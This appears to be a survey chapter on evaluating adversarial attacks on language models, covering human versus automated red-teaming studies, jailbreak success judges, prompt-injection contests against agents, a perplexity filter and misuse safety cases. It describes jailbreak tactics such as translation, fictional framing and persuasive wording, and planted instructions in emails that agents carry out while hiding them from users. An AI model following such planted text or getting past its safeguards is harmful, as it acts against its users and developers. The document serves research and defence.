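Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave writers more freedom. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and classifies a statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of the three answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model chose a different one. After each try, they saw the model's probabilities. Writers got five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

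One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neither".

At least two other people checked every apparent error, and a third broke any ties. The researchers threw out any text on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed. They then trained a stronger model on the collected texts and had people attack it.

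| Round | Target | Texts the model seemed to get wrong | Errors that checkers confirmed | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more varied passages | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |

In the second and third rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. So invalid examples are as much of a problem when people write freely as when a program swaps words. The difference is that Nie and colleagues paid somebody to read each apparent error before counting it.

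Training on one round's texts gave little protection in the next. A BERT model trained on ordinary data scored 0% on the first round's test set, which contains only texts that model got wrong. After training on other texts from that round, it scored 44.2%. On the second round's test set, the same training raised its score only from 28.9% to 32.6%, just below the 33% expected from guessing.

The experiment shows that untrained people could find a confirmed error in good models of the day in a few minutes, without any algorithm. It is little evidence about criminals, because nobody gains anything by tricking an inference model.

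### People attacking a filter that should miss nothing

The same approach takes longer against a classifier built for safety. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked on a program that continues short stories, with a filter meant to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt. They hired contractors to find story excerpts that contained a new injury and still got past the filter. The excerpts didn't have to resemble any original text.

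The attacks came in three rounds, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each. In the first, contractors worked with no help except the classifier's score. In the second, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased their successful texts. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements and insertions, sorted by how much each would lower the score. A language model generated the suggestions, so the tool did much of what BERT-Attack does, except that a person chose which changes to keep.

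The table shows the average number of minutes a contractor needed to find one successful text, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Classifier before any attacks | Classifier trained on all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Training the classifier on the attacks roughly doubled the time attackers needed to fool it. An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement. On 100,033 fresh excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, each version of the classifier missed two or three. Random sampling would take an enormous number of excerpts to distinguish such similar miss rates, but the difference in attackers' time was clear. This is a strong argument for paying people to attack a model that already makes few mistakes.

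The contractors' texts had weaknesses too. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of the unaided examples used for training and in 62% of those written with the tool, though the figure reached 84% in the final test. As the classifier improved, the successful texts also became milder. In a sample of ten against the first classifier, the worst implied that a character had lost a hand. In a sample against the last, the worst merely implied that somebody's father had already died. (One researcher ranked them, without knowing which classifier each text had beaten.)

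The classifier still made serious mistakes. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves attacked the classifiers with the tool, they found texts with direct injuries that the classifiers missed, partly because they used different tactics from the contractors. Twenty-six minutes is therefore only how long these contractors took, and a determined expert might do more damage in the same time.

The filter could also be stricter than most, because the program could write another sentence whenever one was rejected. The researchers set the threshold so low that the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, an error rate that would make a mail filter useless.

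### People against programs

In the word-swap experiment, programs fooled the classifier more often and people used fewer queries. Results from recent contests on AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending email, are also mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and human attacks on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Attackers had to plant text that would make the agent do something its user hadn't asked for. The automated attack, in which a language model proposed new versions of the planted text over as many as 800 queries, succeeded in 69% of the combinations. More than 500 people entered the human contest, and for every combination, at least one of them succeeded.

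The 100% and the 69% measure different things, because several hundred people tried each combination while the program had one run. If, to use invented figures, each of 300 people had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is $1 - 0.98^{300}$, or 99.8%, although each of them is a poor attacker. Nasr and colleagues make the same point and expect the program to do much better with several runs. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

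*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports the opposite result from 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on Crucible, a site where people practise attacking language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 5.2% of users chose to automate their attacks. People who can write an attack program are probably better attackers to begin with, so the gap can't all be credited to the programs.

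Together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest that people do well with few attempts and programs with many. None of these studies limited a program to the number of attempts a person made. The closest comparison is a test by Na and colleagues on other datasets, where TextFooler almost never succeeded within ten queries. A live service that caps attempts also limits an attacker to a few tries, so a test of such an attack should include people. If the attacker has a private copy of the filter, automated search is at least as important. A person with a good tool may do better than either. Ziegler and colleagues found that word suggestions cut their contractors' time by more than a third.

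### What it costs and who does it

Bowman and Dahl, two critics of tests built from models' mistakes, use a wage of $15 an hour in their estimates. At that rate, 1,000 successful texts against the strongest injury classifier would cost about $6,500 with the tool and $11,000 without it, excluding the cost of checking labels. The cost rises as the classifier improves, whereas an automated attack needs only computing time.

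But a tester doesn't need 1,000 texts. Ziegler and colleagues could pay for a fixed number of hours, count the successes and compare classifiers by the average time per success. Ordinary test sets are also expensive for very accurate models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, think that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% requires test sets far larger than today's, and they calculate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. Human attacks are too expensive to run on every new version of a model, but cost isn't a good reason to skip them before an important release.

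Differences between people are harder to deal with. Crowdworkers did better than academics at word swaps, while researchers did better than contractors at finding serious injuries. A large contest doesn't average these differences away. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 28.8% of submissions against one version of Google's Gemini model succeeded without a defence, and 43.7% succeeded against a defence called Spotlighting. Against another company's model, the same defence appeared to cut success from 10.9% to 2.7%. Spotlighting may really have had opposite effects on the two models, but participants differed in skill and chose which challenges to work on and how hard to try, which could also explain the results.

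Prize rules also affect the share of submissions that succeed. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so a person who had already won had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, some of which would fail. The success rate therefore depends on how people pursued the prize as well as how strong the defence was.

Shared rules and fixed budgets can solve most of this within a single study. Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor to a random classifier every working day without saying which one it was, so roughly the same people spent the same amount of effort on each. They equalized time instead of the number of texts, because a weak attacker who needed all week to meet a quota would have distorted the average. Nasr and colleagues say their comparison would be more reliable if every participant had made the same number of attempts at every challenge.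 But 26 minutes in one laboratory is still not comparable with 26 minutes in another, because the contractors, pay and tool are different.

### Texts tailored to one model

People usually write these attacks against one particular model, and researchers then use the collected texts to rank other models. Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can rank first without being better, because it makes different mistakes from the old one and nobody wrote texts to expose them. Collecting only the old model's failures also leaves out everything that model already does well, including skills the task requires.

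The results in *Adversarial NLI* support this. The table shows the accuracy of three language models that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data, including texts from all three rounds.

| Model | Ordinary test texts | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
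| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 5 percentage points on ordinary texts and by 16 on texts that people wrote to fool BERT. On texts written to fool RoBERTa, its lead is less than a point, which is well within the noise for test sets of about 1,000 texts. So whether RoBERTa looks far more robust than BERT or about the same depends on which model people were trying to fool.

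In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues stopped writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model by giving them one picked at random from several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seeds. However, all the copies shared RoBERTa's weaknesses.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined the problem with 18 models. Most of their evidence comes from filtering existing test sets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the texts and removed every text that these classifiers usually got right. With the strongest model as the filter, no model scored above 45% on a dataset where most had scored 80–90%. The ranking of the models depended on which one was used as the filter, and all but the weakest fell several places when the filter came from the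 same pretrained model. Human labellers had also disagreed most on the texts that remained.

That last finding shows the risk of collecting hard texts without checking their labels, since some are hard only because they have no clear answer. But filtering old texts is different from having people write new ones. For human-written sets, Phang and colleagues had only two language models that had served as targets, and they don't draw strong conclusions. They advise evaluating many models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model it was built to defeat.

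The objection doesn't apply when people attack each model separately, because every classifier then faces texts written to fool it, and classifiers are compared by how much effort that takes. Bowman and Dahl reject human-written attacks as a way to build test sets, but say that a competition like this could be part of a healthy system, alongside an ordinary test. The injury-filter study comes close to what they describe, with several classifiers, equal effort spent attacking each, independent labels and a large ordinary test set. The objection still applies when models are ranked on a shared set of old attacks.

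### Comparing defences over time

Live attacks leave no fixed test, so a defence published next year can't be tested against the same attackers. One response is to save the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks selected from a public contest. The researchers ran it on 19 language models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most agents broke their rules in nearly all of the 44 test situations within 10 to 100 attempts. The researchers keep the benchmark private so that developers can't train on it, and plan to update it through later contests.

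Such a collection is fairer if its attacks target many models rather than one, but saved attacks aren't adapted to a new defence. The final injury classifier held up well against the texts that contractors had written to beat its predecessors, yet contractors still broke it in 26 minutes with the tool. Failure on old attacks is therefore informative, but success shows little more than that the old weaknesses are fixed. In line with this, the bird-or-bicycle contest requires a defence to survive all earlier attacks just to enter.

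A better way to compare across years is to have the same people attack an old model alongside each new one, with the same budget. If attackers now need ten minutes for a classifier that used to take twenty, the difference measures how much they have improved. None of these studies did this across years, though Ziegler and colleagues did have the same contractors attack all four versions of their classifier. This method still requires hiring people again for every comparison, and it still can't guarantee robustness. Nobody can list every unambiguous text, so a contest can't produce the certificates that a fixed perturbation set allows. If a defence survives 90 days, that shows only that the people attracted by the prize didn't break it.

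Like TextFooler, the experiments with human writers make the unrealistic assumption that attackers can see the classifier's confidence. In all three, participants saw it after every attempt, and in two the software also pointed out which words to change. Organisers could easily hide the scores and cap the attempts, which would bring the test closer to decision-only access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* notes that public contests have already produced millions of attempts against language models, so plenty of people are willing to try.

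## What takes the place of imperceptibility when the target is a chat model?

A spam filter classifies messages that people send to somebody else, whereas users of a chat model write to the model itself and want its answer. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as one for a script to defraud pensioners. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to comply anyway.

Someone attempting a jailbreak can word the request in any way that brings a useful answer, because they have no existing text to preserve. They wrote the prompt themselves, so they have no reader to deceive. The attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, rather than when a classifier's label changes.

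The old limits on how much an attacker could change a text also kept its correct label the same, a purpose that no longer applies. As Rando and colleagues point out, a harmful answer from a chat model is a failure whatever the prompt was. The model should refuse a request for a fraud script however the user phrases it, so the developer can't excuse a harmful answer by saying that the user changed the wording too much.

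A developer's claim that a model never gives a certain kind of help can be falsifiable without a perturbation set, as long as people agree on what counts as that help. Testers still need some rule about the input, because a user could supply a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, a trivial case that Rando and colleagues mention. The model would then produce harmful text, but the user would gain nothing.

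*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model for jailbreaks as $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$, where $s$ is the criterion for a harmful answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of requests the test should represent, and $\mathcal{C}$ covers conditions such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints. A synonym-swap attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label, so most of the difficulty in testing lies in $\mathcal{C}$. In a jailbreak test, $\mathcal{C}$ usually doesn't limit the wording, and most of the difficulty lies in $s$.

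| | Synonym-swap test | Forbidden request to a chat model | Instructions planted in a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A text that the classifier labels correctly | A request that the model should refuse | A task that a user has given the model |
| Limit on the text | The perturbation set | Usually none | Usually none |
| Person to deceive | A reader of the altered text | Nobody | The user |
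| Success | A wrong label | A harmful answer | An action that the user didn't ask for |

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

Early jailbreak studies counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes this method as easy to run and repeat but a weak sign of compliance, because a response can avoid refusing and still be useless. Classifiers that detect toxic language can also misjudge compliance, because a rude response may not answer the request and a dangerous answer may be polite.

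Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the responses in three ways. They checked for refusal phrases, used a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and had a language model grade the answers by the published instructions of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. The instructions give each response a score of

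$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{a+b-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts as a success, because the threshold is anything above 0.5. An answer rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and counts as a failure.

The table gives average success rates over the three models for three of the attacks and for requests sent unaltered.

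| What the attacker did | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Framed the request as fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Added persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nothing | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks by two of the measures, but it is the worst by the third, the language-model judge, and does worse there than asking directly. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one model and found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The language-model judge isn't always the strictest, though, since it counts many successes for the fictional framing where the classifier counts none. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses, so they can't say how often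 each judge was wrong.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) collected human labels of jailbreak success in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 responses, and the six automatic judges they tested matched their labels on 77% to 92% of them. The judge with the highest agreement missed 18% of the real successes and counted 4% of the failures as successes. These errors matter most when a model is hard to break. If an attack really works 2% of the time and the judge keeps the same error rates, the measured success rate is about 5.6%, and roughly seven in ten of the counted successes are false.

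The number of attempts can change the result as much as the judge does. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 gave no harmful answer to any of the 50 unaltered requests by any of the three measures. When they sent each unaltered request 100 times, all 50 got at least one response without a refusal phrase, and the language-model judge counted a success on 25. Some of these responses were incoherent or off topic, picking the best of 100 gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and Llama 2 is a 2023 model. Even so, a user who only repeats a question may eventually get a harmful answer, much as a spammer who keeps sending ordinary messages may get one through. Success rates from one attempt and from the best of many attempts are therefore not directly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival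 on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

The 50 requests come from AdvBench, a name shared by two unrelated datasets. One is the 2022 collection by Chen and colleagues, on which an attack succeeds if a classifier mislabels an altered text. The other, by Zou and colleagues (2023), is a list of 520 harmful requests for chat models, on which an attack succeeds if the model complies. Some papers confuse them. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits AdvBench to Chen and colleagues in its review of earlier work and to Zou and colleagues in the accompanying table, but its description of many near-identical questions about bombs fits only the list of requests. Readers need to know which dataset a paper means before comparing a figure such as "90% on AdvBench" with other results.

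### When somebody else is looking

When a chat model works on other people's documents, an attacker again has someone to deceive. The attacker can plant instructions in an email, a web page or a code repository, and the model may follow them while working for its user. The user is the victim and may stop the attack if they notice it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public contest that took this into account. Users tend to see only a model's final response, so participants had to make the model carry out a harmful action and also leave no sign of it in that response. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model failed at least sometimes, with rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The usual caution about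 contests applies.)

This contest requires concealment only in what the model writes afterwards, so the planted text can look as strange as the attacker likes. If the user also opens the email, the attacker has a further reason to make that text look unsuspicious or to hide it with invisible characters, but the user still has no clean copy for comparison. In a shared code repository, however, programmers often review changes line by line beside the old version. A reviewer with that view sees every changed word, however good the synonym, so the attacker needs a change that looks innocent.

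### A limit on improbable text

Developers can also use a program to reject prompts that are too improbable, such as the strings of unrelated words and fragments that some automated attacks produce. Boreiko and colleagues turned such a filter into a threat model, in which the attacker may send any text whose improbability stays below a fixed limit.

They measure improbability by *perplexity*, using a table of how often one token (a word or piece of a word) follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens from websites, books, code and Reddit posts. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. For each window it calculates

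$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}, \qquad P(w_n\mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ counts how often a token or a pair of tokens occurs. The method adds 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a kind of average over the seven pairs in the window. A perplexity of 100 means that the typical next token had a chance of 1 in 100.

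Take the sentence "the dog chased the cat over the fence", with each word as one token and invented probabilities:

| Pair | Chance of the second word after the first |
|---|---|
| the dog | 1 in 500 |
| dog chased | 1 in 1,000 |
| chased the | 1 in 4 |
| the cat | 1 in 500 |
| cat over | 1 in 400 |
| over the | 1 in 5 |
| the fence | 1 in 2,000 |

The product of the seven numbers on the right is $4 \times 10^{15}$, and its seventh root, the perplexity, is about 169. If "hounded" replaces "chased", and "hounded" follows "dog" once in two million times and "the" follows "hounded" once in five, the product rises to $10^{19}$ and the perplexity to about 518. Eight unrelated words in a row, with every pair at 1 in 100,000, would have a perplexity of 100,000.

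Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of natural text. The filter rejects the unrelated words but easily accepts "hounded". One strange pair has little effect on an average over seven pairs, so the filter would probably also accept many of the odd synonyms that made human readers suspicious.

The limit defines a new kind of perturbation set, one that doesn't refer to an original text and allows the same prompts whatever the attacker wants. The rule is closer to "unsuspicious" than to "imperceptible", and a program does the checking. It also avoids the weakness that Mangal and colleagues saw in similarity rules based on a second neural network, because anyone can look up a pair in the table and see why the filter rejected it.

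Boreiko and colleagues then tested five published attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. The filter almost completely stopped the two strongest attacks in their original form, but they regained most of their success once the researchers redesigned them to stay under the limit. The best attack succeeded on 89% of requests without the limit and 82% within it. On the smallest Llama 2 model, its success rate fell from 82% to 63%. The three attacks that aimed for natural-sounding text succeeded only 10% to 19% of the time under the limit, so a defence tested only against them would have looked much safer than it was.

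A stricter limit stops more attacks but also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that 95% of ordinary text passed, the best attack had difficulty succeeding more than 25% of the time against that Llama 2 model in a test with 50 requests.

Even the loose limit blocks a lot of ordinary wording in many other languages, because the counts come mostly from English. When the researchers translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29.0% of the German, 37.7% of the French and 68.7% of the Finnish. A company that used it worldwide would therefore block many honest customers. The researchers link the high rates to complex word forms, but the filter rejected 1% of the Russian versions and none of the Korean, so how the tokenizer splits other alphabets probably matters too.

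A likelihood limit also can't stop the requests that worry misuse researchers most, which are written in ordinary language. In tests by Hu and colleagues, chat models trained against small changes to word vectors resisted strange strings but still failed against natural prompts, nearly all of which would fall within the limit. Because the limit allows most of what a real user might type, it is a more realistic test than a synonym list. That range also makes robustness much harder to prove, and Boreiko and colleagues report only the results of their attacks.

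### The loss of a simple problem

Most jailbreak research sets no limit on how much an attacker can change the text. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) think the field has lost something as a result, because such limits used to reflect practical constraints, such as the need to stay undetected, and gave researchers a meaningful test. Jailbreakers rarely need to avoid detection by a person, but researchers still need tests they can repeat and compare.

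The paper by Rando and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025 under the milder title *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, makes a similar complaint. They argue that it has become harder to define success precisely and to search the space of possible prompts well, and that researchers often can't repeat an experiment because companies update their models without saying so. They add that a defence can look perfect if it filters answers with a program much like the judge, since it then blocks the answers that the judge would have counted as successful attacks.

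Weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is. With images, researchers could check a test by removing the limit on changes. If the attack still failed, something was wrong with the test, because an unlimited attacker can submit a different picture. Schwinn and colleagues say that this check doesn't carry over to chat models, where even unlimited automated attacks often fail without a lot of human effort. Boreiko and colleagues report that, on the same version of Llama 3, one attack succeeded on 9% of requests and another on 95%, so a developer who ran only the first might have announced that the model was robust.

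Schwinn and colleagues propose smaller problems with clear answers. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a simple program can detect. They could also train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives one particular hidden input, then have an attacker search for any input that reveals the key. The tester knows that a solution exists and can easily check whether the attack found one. Schwinn and colleagues would also score different harms separately. One existing benchmark counts copying protected text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a design choice rather than weak resistance to attack.

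Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that such problems may have little to do with real misuse. For example, people rather than automated attacks found that most leading models of the time would comply with harmful requests put politely or in the past tense. Companies also filter prompts and answers and check user behaviour in their products, and a secret-key test of a bare model leaves all of this out. And because models change so fast, a solution to a small problem may be obsolete by the time anyone publishes it.

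Some researchers welcome the loss of the simple problem because they think small changes to pictures were always a stand-in for the real one, which the field is now working on. Rando and colleagues describe this view but don't share it. They see two good reasons to do this research, finding real security problems and understanding how attacks work, and think researchers should state which purpose each paper serves. In their view, showing that a product can cause clear and immediate harm is worthwhile even when nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems, and they doubt that a field that can't solve those will solve the harder ones.

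The evidence supports both complaints. Automated attacks missed the polite questions, which is a good reason to test concrete misuse. But the translation attack that scored either 96.0% or 2.7% also tested concrete misuse, with real harmful requests, and its result was nearly useless until somebody read the answers.

### Counting the attacker's time

A misuse test can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much effort the attacker needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test in detail. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one covers an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

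The assumed attacker is a "novice", a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. A red team, people the developer pays to attack the system, then tries to get those answers from the protected assistant. The attackers may send anything, in any wording and any order.

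The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the same model would give without safeguards. An answer that doesn't refuse but doesn't help either therefore scores 0. A curve for each attacker shows how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. Ziegler and colleagues similarly timed contractors attacking an injury filter, but they measured the time for single successes.

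Account bans need to be handled separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, instead of banning attackers, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A different team works out how long it would take to get a new account past identity checks, and that determines how much time to add.

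The developer then estimates how many people would give up. The estimate depends on the chance that a novice succeeds after a given amount of time, with and without the assistant, and on how long novices are willing to spend. The table gives a simplified example, with all numbers invented, in which the safeguards take up three weeks of each attacker's time.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
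|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10 weeks | 40% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Expected successes per 1,000 novices | | 2.4 | 10.0 | 6.8 |

The unprotected assistant adds 7.6 successes per 1,000 novices, and the protected one adds 4.4. The safeguards remove the risk from people who give up after a month but hardly reduce it for those who will work for most of a year. An attack success rate wouldn't reflect this difference because it doesn't account for who would still be trying.

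The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper is hypothetical, so the paper contains no measured hours and doesn't show that any real assistant is safe. Several of its inputs would also be hard to measure. Nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist, and the paper relies partly on surveys of experts. The red team has to be at least as capable as the novices it stands in for, and the set of requests has to be representative. The calculation covers only novices, so the risk from a well-funded group would need a separate argument.

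The most serious difficulty is that attackers share what they find. One skilled person might spend 200 hours on a method that works for every request and then post it online, after which a novice needs only a few minutes. A red team's average time would then badly overstate the effort an attacker needs. The developer in the example therefore keeps a red team searching after release, including on social media and black markets, pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. It also estimates how much risk would build up if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and commits to fixing or restricting the assistant within about a month of seeing the risk rise towards its limit. Clymer and colleagues call that month an arbitrary placeholder that each real developer would have to replace with its own estimate.
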